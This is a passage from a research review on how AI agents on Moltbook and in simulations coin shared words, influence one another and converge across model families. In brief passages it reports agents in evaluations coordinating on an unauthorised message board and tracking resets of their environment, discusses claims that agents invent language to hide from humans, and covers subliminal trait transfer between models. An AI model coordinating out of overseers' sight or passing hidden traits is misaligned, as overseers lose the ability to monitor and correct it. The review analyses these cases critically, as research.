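Price, Baronchelli and colleagues looked for the same process among agents that were not playing a naming game (*AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, December 2026). They followed newly coined names through 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and the public social network Moltbook.

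Agents in every setting coined many names, but few spread to other agents. One that did was "clean null", which agents in one town used when a sound test of a claim had found no effect (Baronchelli, 2026, *Neuralese in plain English*). One agent later added CLEAN_NULL to the result codes of a grading tool. Both words are ordinary English, but someone reading the code would need to know what the tool counted as a sound test.

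Simple copying would result in only a few words spreading, so the small number that spread doesn't show that agents are reluctant to adopt each other's words. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) examined 1,201 usernames that agents chose on a public wiki, with no instruction about what to call themselves. The agents built the names from pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The names contained 4,128 pieces, but only 256 different ones. Newcomers used a piece about as often as it appeared in the last thirty names. If two in ten of those names contained "Scout", about two in ten newcomers put "Scout" in theirs.

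Under this kind of copying, most new words die out by chance. Suppose one name in the last thirty contains a new piece, and each newcomer has a 1 in 30 chance of using it. The chance that none of the next thirty newcomers does is:

(29/30)³⁰ ≈ 0.36

After that, the piece has left the list of recent names, so newcomers can no longer copy it. Even a piece that survives this stage has no advantage over the others. In the naming game, by contrast, a word that is already common tends to become more common, because it produces more successes.

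In the wiki data, though, some pieces may have been common at certain times for reasons other than copying. For example, "Sep" was among the eight most frequent, and agents that wrote the current date into their names would have produced a run of "Sep" without reading other agents' names.

### Exposure, closeness and length

Price and colleagues found that agents were more likely to adopt a name after more exposure to it, and that adoption peaked near the agent that coined it. Influence would produce both patterns, but so would shared circumstances, because nearby agents are more likely to be working on the same project and to need a name for the same thing. Researchers could separate these explanations only by assigning feeds at random.

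Agents also adopted shorter names more often, both in the towns and on Moltbook. This may be because a short name is easier to fit into a new sentence. But agents may give short names to things they expect to mention often, and those names would then spread because of what they refer to.

What a name refers to affects whether it spreads. The names that spread across a town within hours were mostly for tools and proposals. When the agents in one town tried to write outside their simulation, a burst of new names followed. Agents in the towns could build a tool and ask the others to vote on registering it. Once it was registered, any agent could call it by name. Baronchelli reports that agents built 50 such tools, 29 of which were each used by at least eight of the ten agents in a town. This is good evidence that useful tools spread, but weaker evidence that words do, because an agent can't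 use a tool without writing its name.

The follow-up experiments remove this problem. Populations of ten agents played a guessing game about six objects that had no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen labelled the objects with words such as "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. In a further test with 20 new populations, Baronchelli reports how often two agents used the same word for an object in the last 20 rounds:

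| Where the two agents come from | Same word for the object |
|---|---|
| The same population | 63% |
| Different populations | 16% |

The second row is a baseline that measures agreement between populations that never met. They agree to some extent because Qwen agents are likely to think of colour words whether or not they interact. The researchers also raised this baseline by pairing objects across populations in whatever way gave the most agreement. Interaction therefore accounts for most of the 63%. But the agents in this test needed a common label to play the game well, and they all ran on Qwen.

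### Keeping a word and keeping its meaning

Some coinages last on Moltbook. Baronchelli says that about half of the names that agents widely adopted in the forum's first two weeks reappeared in April or later. Those names outlasted the threads where they began, though they may not have remained popular.

Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, give the example of "crustafarian", a word for followers of a religious movement that agents founded on Moltbook. More than 521 agents in over 80 submolts used it. That is wide use for a coined word, but those agents were only about 0.3% of the 170,000 or more then registered.

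Lin and colleagues argue that words can spread on Moltbook without settling into a stable meaning. They trained a separate set of word embeddings on each of eight weeks of posts and measured how far words moved from one week to the next. The average cosine distance was 0.226 on Moltbook and 0.120 on Reddit. They also compared each word's 25 nearest neighbours from week to week and found less overlap on Moltbook than on Reddit.

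Their explanation is that conversations on Moltbook don't change the underlying models, so nothing accumulates. That is true of the models' weights, but agents can keep a word and its meaning in their notes or persona files. The distances also partly reflect how varied the usage was at any one time. Moltbook's score was still elevated when Lin and colleagues shuffled text between weeks to remove any real change over time. The result is also an average over thousands of words, so it doesn't show that the meaning of "crustafarian" drifted. Still, two model families could both use a coinage and mean different things by it, which a count of shared words would miss.

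### Codes made under pressure

Other researchers give agents a strong reason to develop a shared code. Schmidt Sciences' *AI agents evolve their own languages* (2026), by Elias Stengel-Eskin, Simon Kirby and Hale Sirin, introduces GlossoGen, an open-source platform for such experiments. In one scenario, an alien called a Veyru, which gives off sounds and colours, falls dangerously ill on Earth. One agent is with the alien but knows nothing about its anatomy, and the other is a doctor who can't see it. The first must describe the symptoms, the second must give instructions, and the Veyru gets worse if they take too long.

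The scenario combines several conditions that favour a new code:

- Neither agent can do the task without information from the other.
- The things they need to describe have no familiar names.
- Long messages cost time.
- The same kind of task comes up again and again, so a shorthand agreed once keeps saving time.

The platform also includes a spot-the-difference game, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues illustrate the change by comparing its first round with its fourteenth. By default, the agents can't run code or reach anything outside the experiment, so researchers can rule out contact with outside agents as the source of a new word.

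One of GlossoGen's research questions is how agents learn a code that began before they joined. A newcomer could work out the code from earlier messages and their results, or another agent could explain it. The distinction matters most if the newcomer runs on a weaker model, which may copy the form of a message without connecting it to what it refers to. In Davidson and colleagues' maze experiments, the weaker GPT-4.1 mini took up conventions that the stronger o3 had introduced. Giving the weaker model a new problem that needs the same code would test whether it has learned the code, since a model that only repeats old messages should fail.

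Agents can also develop shorthand on real tasks. During the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's evaluations exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. According to Baronchelli, the word RESETWATCH first appeared in one agent's message about a reset. A second agent then used it as the name of a system it built to record each reset of their environment. Agents used HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions on shared infrastructure. An agent that misunderstood these words could disrupt what the others were doing.

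Reports of such shorthand can overstate how far it departs from human language. Fernández de Lis (2026), in *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out*, covered newer Emergence World towns, in some of which up to half of all messages were indecipherable. Baronchelli (2026), in an essay also titled *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, objects that the study doesn't show agents inventing an entirely new language or deliberately hiding what they said. Some messages were compressed, and others relied on local metaphors or on jargon with no clear referent. For example, agents in one town called independent reviewers "cold hands". Nobody had told the agents to coin expressions or rewarded them for it, but each town ran only once.

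### Why forum talk may differ

Most of the forces that produce a shared code in these tasks are weak or missing on Moltbook. If one agent calls the end of its session a "lull" and the next calls it a "pause", they can still understand each other, and neither needs the other's help to finish a job. An agent on a forum also meets many partners, so a shorthand it shares with one may only confuse the rest. The quick spread of a code among ten agents in a rescue game is therefore poor evidence that agents on a forum will adopt each other's words.

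Experiments under task pressure could also understate how far words spread on forums. Hundreds of agents used "Crustafarian", though it served no purpose in any task. A word on a forum might spread because it names a group or appears in popular posts, and neither applies in a rescue game. To test this, researchers would need to plant words in open-ended discussions and vary only whether agents have to work together.

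### Do coinages cross between families?

Neither the abstract of Price and colleagues' paper nor Baronchelli's account of it breaks adoption down by model family, so we can't tell from them whether names coined by Claude agents on Moltbook reached GPT agents or stayed mostly among other Claude agents. A breakdown would be difficult anyway, because Moltbook doesn't show which model an agent runs on.

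Even with reliable labels, simply counting adopters would give the wrong answer. Suppose a Claude agent coins a phrase that 800 Claude agents and 200 GPT agents read:

| | Claude agents that adopt it | GPT agents that adopt it | Adopters from the coiner's family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family makes no difference | 40 of 800 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80% |
| Claude agents adopt it more readily | 48 of 800 (6%) | 2 of 200 (1%) | 96% |

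In the first row, four out of five adopters are Claude agents only because more Claude agents read the phrase. Researchers would need to compare adoption rates among agents with the same exposure and check how often each family produces the phrase without having read it.

A coinage that crosses between families is good evidence of influence, but it doesn't bring the families closer together. Before anyone coined the phrase, both families' rates of using it were zero. In the first row the rates are still equal, and in the second they now differ by five percentage points. Contact reduces an existing difference only when a family takes up something the other already did more often, such as Claude Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation.

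## Do agents on Moltbook change as they take part?

If other agents have a lasting influence on an agent, its later posts should resemble what it has read more than its earlier posts did. Researchers can use Moltbook's public record to look for such changes in thousands of agents, but they cannot break the results down by model family. Li and colleagues made the first large attempt and found almost no change.

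### The first twelve days

They collected 290,251 posts and about 1.84 million comments, from the launch to 8 February 2026. To study vocabulary, they took every phrase of one to five words that appeared at least twice and calculated two rates for each day:

birth rate = phrases that appear for the first time that day / phrases active that day

death rate = phrases that appeared for the last time the day before / phrases active the day before

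A phrase counts as active from its first appearance (its birth) to its last (its death). The birth rate fell steeply after the launch and levelled off above zero, while the death rate rose and then fluctuated. Both rates should approach zero if agents were settling on a fixed common vocabulary, and neither did.

This is weak evidence against convergence. Every phrase is new on the first day, so the birth rate must start at 100% and fall. A phrase that agents use once every two weeks will seem to die within a twelve-day record. Long phrases also rarely recur in anyone's writing, and the study has no human forum for comparison. Agents could also keep producing new phrases while sharing more of the phrases they use most.

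The stable daily centre of the forum's posts is also less informative than it looks. Suppose any two posts have an average similarity of *ρ*, whether or not they come from the same day, and each day has *N* posts. For embeddings of length one, the expected similarity between two days' centres is roughly:

*ρ* / (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*N*)

If the average similarity between individual posts, *ρ*, is 0.1, the centres of two days' posts have a similarity of 0.69 with 20 posts a day and 0.999 with 10,000. The interaction records contain 19 agents for 28 January and more than 23,000 for 4 February. The centre would therefore have seemed to settle as the forum grew, even if no agent had changed how it wrote. The low similarity between individual posts is better evidence, because the number of posts doesn't affect it in this way.

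Li and colleagues then ran three tests on individual agents:

- **Drift.** They split the history of each agent with at least ten posts into two halves and compared the average embeddings. Most agents shifted modestly, in no common direction. They were as likely to move away from the forum's overall centre as towards it.
- **Votes.** They took ten consecutive posts by an agent and compared the three with the highest scores to the three with the lowest. The agent's next ten posts moved no closer to the popular ones than they did when the researchers shuffled the scores.
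- **Comments.** Between the 20 posts before a comment and the 20 after it, the change in similarity to the post commented on centred on zero, much as it did for random posts from the same day. Counting shared phrases instead of comparing embeddings gave the same result.

They conclude that agents on Moltbook interact without influencing each other, and that an agent's model or initial prompt probably determines its course.

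### What the null result could miss

The comment test covers only the separate posts that an agent writes after commenting, not the comment itself. An agent that copies a post's wording in its reply and then returns to its usual style would show no change. The result is therefore compatible with the accommodation that other researchers found within conversations.

Small lasting changes could also escape notice. Suppose an agent reuses a phrase from the post in one of its next 20 posts, which raises that post's similarity to the original by 0.10. The average over the 20 posts rises by only 0.005. If similarity varies between posts with a standard deviation of 0.10, the difference between two sets of 20 varies by chance with a standard deviation of:

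0.10 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.032

The effect, a shift of 0.005, is about a sixth of the standard deviation across individual cases (about 0.03), so it is too small to see in a graph of them. But it would be obvious in the average over 10,000 independent cases, which would have a standard error of about 0.0003. Li and colleagues probably had enough data to find such a shift, but they describe the shape of the distributions and give no average with a margin of error. Their result is much stronger evidence against large changes in what agents write about than against small changes in how they write.

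The agents in the test may also be unusual, because an agent needs 40 posts to fill both windows and the average author in the dataset wrote only 7.5. Commenting was even more concentrated, with three accounts writing about a quarter of all comments. A spam account that posts the same advertisement everywhere would show no influence from other agents, and many such accounts could hide any influence on ordinary agents.

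### Local habits, rewards and quarrels

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that respond much more to each other. Its data cover 148,335 agents from Moltbook's launch to 28 February.

The study looked for local norms in 189 submolts with at least 100 posts. An algorithm clustered each submolt's posts by their embeddings. A language model then read the ten posts nearest the centre of each cluster and judged whether they followed a clear norm. It found a clear norm in 406 of the 861 clusters, and 130 submolts (68.8%) had at least one such cluster.

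This shows that many submolts contain recurring kinds of post, but not that agents learned them there. The ten posts nearest a centre will inevitably resemble each other. Spam can also be mistaken for a norm. Token-minting messages, short blocks of code for a cryptocurrency scheme, made up 57.2% of posts in the dataset and 96% of those on 9 February. An owner can set up an agent to send these messages before it has read anything.

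The reaction to this spam is better evidence that agents respond to the forum. In submolts devoted to other subjects, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts about the minting messages, and 305 of them were complaints. Some complaints came from submolts that the spam had never reached. These agents took a topic from the forum, but they could still write about it in their own style.

Feng and colleagues also report that agents drift away from their personas after they are rewarded with upvotes. They compared the posts of 9,214 agents with each agent's public description of itself, before and after the agent's most upvoted post. Average similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and it fell for 71% of agents.

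The comparison has no control group, so the reward may not have caused the fall in similarity. A separate analysis covered agents active for at least a week, without selecting those that had been rewarded, and their average similarity to their descriptions also fell, from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. The wave of minting messages could also have produced much of the fall after an agent's most popular post, because an agent that started minting then would be writing text unrelated to any persona. Feng and colleagues don't describe removing those messages from this comparison. A better test would compare the rewarded agents with others that joined at the same time and wrote similar posts but received few votes. Even a real drift from the persona would not show that agents were becoming more alike, since each could drift in its own direction.

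Their evidence on conflict concerns a much shorter period. A language model labelled comments as hostile if they attacked another agent. When a post was hostile, 13.7% of its comments were too, compared with 3.6% under other posts. When the first comment was hostile, 25.9% of later comments were too, compared with 11.1% otherwise. Some threads probably attract hostility because of their subject, so not all of this is contagion. But the pattern is consistent with the experiments in which a partner's text changed a model's next reply.

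Other emotions did not spread so simply. Dube and colleagues classified the emotion in posts and in direct replies, leaving out neutral text:

| Emotion of the post | Replies with the same emotion | Replies classified as fear |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 43.2% | 32.3% |
| Anger | 15.7% | 40.7% |
| Sadness | 11.0% | 38.0% |

The emotion classifier labeled far more replies to angry posts as fear than as anger. Dube and colleagues warn that the classifier, which was trained on human writing, may label cautious, hedged text as fear. If so, agents often replied cautiously whatever the emotion of the post, which looks more like a shared habit than imitation.

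### Agents that stay and agents that leave

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measured different things:

| What the researchers compared | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comments after hostile and other first comments | One thread | Conflict rose from 11.1% to 25.9% |
| An agent's posts before and after a comment | 20 posts each way | Change centred on zero |
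| An agent's posts before and after its most popular post | Up to a month | Similarity to persona fell from 0.345 to 0.256 |
| Posts within a submolt | One month pooled | Clear norms in 68.8% of submolts |

An agent can get drawn into a quarrel and still write its next post as usual. Each submolt can have its own templates while the forum as a whole stays varied. The data also differ. Li and colleagues' record ended the day before the minting wave peaked, and they removed posts that appeared more than 1,000 times without variation.

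*Attraction, Not Adaptation* provides the most useful test of slow change so far. It covers 18 weeks, while neither of the two studies above covers more than five. Posts within some submolts became more alike over that time. To find out why, Li, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the agents active in at least ten of the 18 weeks. In most of the 31 submolts with enough such agents, these long-term members didn't grow more alike, and in some they grew less alike. No submolt that converged overall showed a significant increase in similarity among its long-term members.

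If agents were adapting to their communities, the ones that stayed longest should have changed most. The researchers conclude that submolts became more uniform mainly because of who joined and who left. This is good evidence against strong adaptation, but the groups of long-term members may be too small to reveal a weak trend. These members may also have suited their submolts from the start, leaving them little room to move closer.

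The researchers subtracted each week's platform-wide average to guard against model updates, but this would also mostly hide any style that spread across the whole forum.

### Is Moltbook more uniform than a human forum?

Comments on a forum can be similar without becoming more similar over time, and human forums give an idea of how much similarity to expect. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) compared the first 15 comments in each thread from Moltbook and from Reddit before ChatGPT. They also had GPT-5.2 generate comments on the same Reddit posts, with and without personas.

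| Who wrote the comments | Average similarity within a thread |
|---|---|
| People on Reddit | 0.225 |
| Agents on Moltbook | 0.321 |
| GPT-5.2 with varied personas | 0.458 |
| GPT-5.2 without personas | 0.541 |

Comments on Moltbook were more alike than comments by people, but less alike than those by a single model playing many characters. This was true in discussions of technology, gaming, relationships and entertainment. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that Moltbook's comments may have varied more than the single model's because its agents came from different model families and could choose their communities.

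The mix of model families is a plausible explanation for the difference in similarity, but it is untested. Moltbook threads covered different subjects from the Reddit threads, and their comments averaged 68 words, about twice the length of comments by people or the personas. Agents on Moltbook also have different owners, tools and notes. Researchers could isolate the effect of family by rerunning the simulation with the same posts and personas but with models from several families. If similarity fell towards 0.321, the mix of families would explain much of the difference.

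*Social Simulacra in the Wild* found that Moltbook's communities share vocabulary mostly because they share authors. A third of the agents wrote in more than one of the five communities studied, compared with 0.5% of people on Reddit. A classifier that guessed a text's community from its words was right for 60.3% of Moltbook texts and 74.1% of Reddit texts. When the texts came only from authors who wrote in a single community, its accuracy rose to 80.2% on Moltbook and stayed at about 73.5% on Reddit.

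Individual agents were also much easier to recognise than people. Given 50 authors and ten texts by each, the researchers' classifier identified the right author 80.0% of the time on Moltbook and 30.4% on Reddit. Part of this gap could come from agents that keep to one topic or repeat a template, but agents remained easier to recognise than people when the classifier used only eight features of style, such as sentence length and the rate of questions. Agents would be hard to tell apart if they had all come to talk alike, but the data cover only two weeks, so we can't tell whether they were becoming easier or harder to recognise.

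Contact with AI text can also increase variety. In a separate experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, 221 students discussed Thanksgiving online, some in threads that included AI agents. The average similarity between the students' own posts was 0.40 without agents and about 0.30 with them. The experiment had only three threads in each condition and studied changes in people, not agents, but it is a reason not to assume that participants will become more alike by reading each other's posts.

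### How much do people steer?

Some of the text on Moltbook reflects a person's decisions about what to post, and this makes a record of changing agents harder to interpret. Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to identify steering from the timing of posts. An OpenClaw agent wakes on a timer, so it should post at fairly regular intervals unless its owner intervenes. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

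coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval

Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 authors with at least five posts, Li classified 15.3% as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear.

These shares depend heavily on the method. In a draft dated five days earlier, Li used a smaller dataset and included authors with three or four posts. That draft classed 26.5% as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. It also found more promotional content and more owners without followers among irregular posters. Neither pattern was significant in the later version, so the timing measure has less independent support than it did in the draft.

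Irregular timing can also arise without a person. If an agent wakes on a strict schedule and posts on each visit with probability *p*, its coefficient is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts on one visit in ten would have a coefficient of about 0.95 and count as unclear. An outage can raise the coefficient further, and Moltbook was offline for 44 hours during the study. An agent with ten intervals of four hours and one of 48 hours has a coefficient of 1.58, so it would count as human-influenced unless the researcher removed the gap.

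The shutdown provides a check on whether irregular timing reflects human involvement. Owners had to reconnect their agents by hand afterwards, so attentive owners would be expected to return first. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the authors who posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, which supports the link. But both figures appear in the earlier draft, so they don't test the revised classification. Regular timing also doesn't guarantee autonomy, since a person can write a script that posts advertisements every hour.

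It seems safe to conclude that people steered a substantial share of the activity, but not that the share was 54.8%. Li also found that none of six viral phenomena on the forum began with a clearly autonomous agent. People can also carry influence between agents. For example, the owner of a Gemini agent might see a screenshot of a Claude agent's post and tell the Gemini agent to write about the same thing. The Claude agent's post would then have made the two agents' posts more alike, even if the Gemini agent never read it.

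### What could make a borrowed phrase last?

An agent can easily copy a post that is in its prompt, but that influence seems to fade quickly. Li estimates that features of an opening post have a half-life of 0.58 reply levels in threads that people started and 0.72 in autonomous ones, which would leave 30% to 38% of the original influence after one level. These estimates are based on few deeper replies, because nearly 94% of comments replied directly to a post.

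Dube and colleagues found an opposite trend in overall similarity. Comments' average similarity to the original post rose from 0.230 at the first level to 0.288 at the second and 0.335 at the third. They suggest that only focused discussions reach the third level, so the increase doesn't show that agents remember more as a thread goes on.

A phrase can outlast a thread even if no agent remembers it. Suppose 40 agents read each post that contains the phrase, and each has a 2% chance of using it in a new post. Each use then leads to 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 further uses on average, so the phrase dies out after about 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 uses in total. With 60 readers, each use leads to 1.2 more on average, and the phrase can keep spreading. Dube and colleagues compare the stream of posts to an external memory that the agents share. An agent may repeat the phrase only because it has just read it again,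 and would stop if its owner gave it a different feed.

A change in an agent lasts only if it is stored in the agent's notes or persona file. But Dube and colleagues report that OpenClaw shortens files of more than 20,000 characters, so a saved phrase may not reach later prompts. Stored text also disappears with the agent, and about three quarters of the agents that Li first classed as autonomous no longer appeared in the longer record.

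Dube and colleagues predict that agents would learn from each other if the software saved forum posts automatically. Researchers could test this by giving identical agents the same feed and letting only half of them keep notes. After a week, they would remove the feed and compare how often the two groups still used its phrases. If only the note-takers kept using them, stored memory would be the reason.

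### If developers train on forum posts

A borrowed phrase can enter a model itself only through further training. Every agent running on that model could then use the phrase without reading it. Feng and colleagues combined ten public datasets of Moltbook posts, so a developer could easily include such text in training data. None of the studies of Moltbook shows that a developer has done so.

Moltbook would make up only a small part of a large training set. Its 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments come to roughly 1.8 billion tokens, based on Dube and colleagues' average lengths. That is 0.018% of a training set of ten trillion tokens. A developer who used the posts for fine-tuning would give them much more weight.

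A model can pick up wording from any author whose text it trains on. It can also acquire traits that the text doesn't mention, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the usual experiment, a "teacher" model that has been given a preference, such as a love of cats, writes lists of numbers. A "student" model trained on those lists may then name cats as its favourite animal. According to *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this transfer largely required the teacher and student to share a base model.

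Newer experiments show that traits can pass between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, a Qwen model with a preference for cats wrote one million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama student did so in only a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. The paper also cites work in which traits passed between families more readily through ordinary language than through numbers. That finding is more relevant to forums, where agents post in ordinary language.

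*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. Some pairs came from different developers, but others, such as Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, belonged to the same family. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen student became much better at counting letters after training on ordinary answers from a Qwen teacher with that skill. The skill did not cross between families in a separate test, where Nvidia's Nemotron trained on answers from a Qwen model and scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control.

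*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Adding a particular direction, called a steering vector, to a model's internal activity can often produce a trait. A teacher model's text carries faint traces of that direction, and training on the text pushes the student model the same way. But part of the direction is specific to the teacher, so a student from another family learns less from the same traces. The researchers tested this by checking whether one model's direction made another model's text easier to predict. The direction helped less between Qwen and OLMo than between two OLMo models.

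If these results carry over to forum posts, model families trained on those posts would pick up each other's visible phrases and subjects, but each might absorb hidden traits more readily from its own family's posts. That could preserve some differences even as vocabularies converged. The experiments differ greatly from this situation, though, because the students trained on large amounts of text from one teacher, not on a mixture from thousands of agents. Training would also change every agent on the new model at once, so its effects would appear suddenly when owners upgraded.

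### What is missing without family labels

None of the Moltbook studies in this section separates agents by verified model family. They can show whether agents in general changed, but a shift in one family could be hard to detect in the average. Suppose a quarter of agents run on GPT and their posts move 0.02 closer to the posts they comment on, while the other agents' posts don't change. The average shift would be only 0.005. If people dictate half of the GPT agents' posts and those posts don't change, the average shift would fall to 0.0025.

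If Claude agents moved towards the posts they answered and GPT agents moved away by the same amount, the movements would cancel and a graph of all agents would centre on zero. The distance between the two families could still have grown, shrunk or stayed the same, depending on whose posts they were answering.

Removing human-steered posts would not solve the problem, because irregular timing is an unreliable sign of steering and does not reveal an agent's model family. More data of the same kind would not solve it either. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) sampled Moltbook's feed repeatedly to track its overall meaning, but the researchers could not control who was posting, what the posters' prompts contained or what they had read. Wilson and colleagues knew which model each of their agents used, but even they did not assign the agents' feeds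 at random.

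## Does the family that posts most, or draws most replies, pull the others towards it?

A family can dominate a forum by volume, if it writes more posts than the others, or by attention, if agents read and answer its posts more often. It can also have more pull per exposure, if each of its posts changes a reader more. These don't always occur together. A family may write many dull posts that get little attention, or draw many replies from agents who only disagree with it.

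A family's influence on a reader depends on the number of posts it writes, multiplied by the share of them the reader sees and by how far each one shifts the reader's views. Suppose Claude agents write 80 posts in a day and GPT agents write 20. Another agent reads one in ten of the Claude posts and four in ten of the GPT posts, so it reads eight of each. If each GPT post shifts that agent twice as far as a Claude post does, the GPT agents have twice the influence on it, despite writing a quarter as many posts.

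### Volume in a simple averaging model

The standard model of influence by averaging dates from DeGroot's work in 1974. Each agent's next position is a weighted average of the positions it reads and its own. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, write it as:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *W* *x*(*t*)

Here *x* lists every agent's position. Each row of *W* holds the weights one agent gives to itself and all the others, and these weights add up to 1.

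Suppose family A writes 80% of the posts on a forum and affirms some claim in 0.8 of them. Family B writes the other 20% and affirms the claim in 0.2 of them. The feed average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If every agent moves a tenth of the way towards that average, the families end up at:

A: 0.8 + 0.1 × (0.68 − 0.8) = 0.788

B: 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.68 − 0.2) = 0.248

B moves four times as far as A because A writes four times as many posts. But A's volume doesn't make the families converge any faster. The gap between them shrinks by a tenth, from 0.60 to 0.54, and it would shrink by the same amount if each family wrote half the posts, which would put them at 0.77 and 0.23. The split does change where they would eventually meet, which is 0.68 when A writes four times as many posts and 0.50 when each writes half.

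The average over the whole forum is a poor guide to any of this:

| | A affirms | B affirms | Gap | Forum average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A writes 80% of posts, before influence | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.680 |
| A writes 80% of posts, after influence | 0.788 | 0.248 | 0.540 | 0.680 |
| A writes 50% of posts, no influence | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| A's share grows to 80%, no influence | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.680 |

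In the top two rows, the average stays the same although both families change. In the bottom two, it rises from 0.50 to 0.68 only because A now writes more of the posts, which is called a composition effect. Neither family has changed. On Moltbook, a rise like this might mean only that owners had started more agents on one developer's models.

DeGroot's model also assumes that agents keep no tie to their original position. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds one:

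*x*(*t* + 1) = *S* *W* *x*(*t*) + (*I* − *S*) *x*(1)

*S* contains each agent's susceptibility to others, from 0 to 1, and *x*(1) contains the starting positions. If every agent has a susceptibility of 0.1 and weights posts by their share of the feed, A and B reach 0.788 and 0.248 after one round and stay there, because the feed average is still 0.68 and each agent's position still depends partly on where it started. This model is probably the better description of a forum where agents return to the same model and persona file on every visit, and it fits the short-lived influence seen on Moltbook.

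He and colleagues fitted both models to real discussions between language models. Five copies of one model discussed a fictional man called Noah for 20 rounds, each starting with a different assigned attitude, and a classifier scored how positive each message was. The estimated susceptibility was high, from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large. But the prompt told agents to combine the others' messages with their own earlier opinions, and no model had a prior view of Noah to return to. In another group, with one model from each of five families, some models had more influence than others. Each model also started with a different attitude, so either the family or the starting attitude could explain the difference.

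### Which models draw replies

In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) measured attention directly. They ran 214 simulated social networks, each with 20 to 40 agents running on a mix of two to four models. They used five open-weight models of similar size: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen3, Zhipu's GLM-4 and Mistral's Magistral Small.

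The personas came from real Moltbook agents. Each prompt contained an agent's name, self-description and up to five of its old posts, but not the name of the model. Every model had the same number of agents in each run, and the researchers rotated the models among the personas between runs so that a popular persona couldn't make one model look popular.

Each run had 100 steps, and about 30% of the agents acted in each step. An active agent saw a feed of 20 posts, ranked by comments and age, with some random noise, and could open a thread, comment or write a post. The feed didn't show how many comments a post had.

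The main measure is excess engagement from family X to family Y:

*H*(X→Y) = observed share / expected share − 1

The observed share is the fraction of all comments, excluding agents' comments on their own posts, that X's agents wrote on Y's posts. The expected share is what random commenting would produce. With ten Qwen agents and ten gpt-oss agents, Qwen's comments on gpt-oss posts should make up 10/20 × 10/19, or 26.3%, of the total. In such runs *H* averaged +0.16, meaning these comments made up about 30.5%. Because the expected share depends only on group sizes, a family that comments a lot scores higher towards every family. The average over all the families that comment on Y is therefore more informative than the score for one pair.

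All five models commented more than expected on gpt-oss posts, with an average *H* of +0.39. In the two- and three-model runs that included it, gpt-oss received 1.42 times its fair share of comments on average, and it was the most-commented family in 94% of those runs. Every model, including Magistral itself, commented less than expected on Magistral posts. The same persona drew 11.5 comments per post when run on gpt-oss and 8.9 when run on Magistral.

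Roytburg and Ippolito then asked how much of the variation in comments per post they could predict from an agent's model, and how much from its persona:

| Models in the network | Explained by model | Explained by persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

They suggest that model effects may come to dominate as networks become more varied. The advantage of model over persona looks solid, since it was even larger when they tested the predictions on held-out data with three or four models. The growth in model effects is harder to interpret, because the 24 four-model runs in the table all included both gpt-oss and Magistral, the most and least popular models, while only one of the ten possible pairs does. The difference between models was therefore bound to matter more in the four-model runs.

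Arithmetic also explains part of the growth in gpt-oss's lead. If agents were always twice as likely to comment on a gpt-oss agent's posts as on another agent's, gpt-oss would get 1.33 times its fair share of comments among two models, 1.5 times among three and 1.6 times among four. It received 65% of comments in two-model runs and 50% in three-model runs, which correspond to nearly equal preferences of about 1.9 and 2.0 times. In the four-model runs, other families' average *H* towards gpt-oss rose from +0.48 to +0.93, more than a constant preference can explain.

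The gpt-oss agents wrote longer posts, which accounts for some of the extra comments they drew. Adjusting for length roughly halved their advantage in comments per post.

### What happens when a family can post freely

These results concern attention rather than volume of posts, because the simulator limited each family's share of posts. When a family rose more than five percentage points above its fair share, its agents could only comment until the balance recovered.

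Roytburg and Ippolito removed the cap in a smaller test with one random seed. GLM-4 then wrote 74% to 83% of all posts and drew most of the engagement because it posted so much. In the three-model network with gpt-oss, the average *H* towards gpt-oss fell from +0.27 to −0.52, which means it went from receiving 1.27 times its fair share of comments to about half. Agents had not particularly favoured GLM-4's posts when the cap was on. A family can therefore draw the most replies on a live forum even if agents don't prefer its posts.

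Qwen agents' preference for gpt-oss also depended on how the feed was ranked. It disappeared (*H* = −0.03) when every agent saw the same ranking, with no random noise, and rose to *H* = +0.35 when the ranking was almost random. A forum that shows everyone the same top posts could hide a preference that agents would follow if they had more choice.

Popularity didn't snowball either. Other families' excess engagement with gpt-oss averaged +0.50 in the first quarter of a run and +0.25 in the last.

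### Do other models adopt the popular style?

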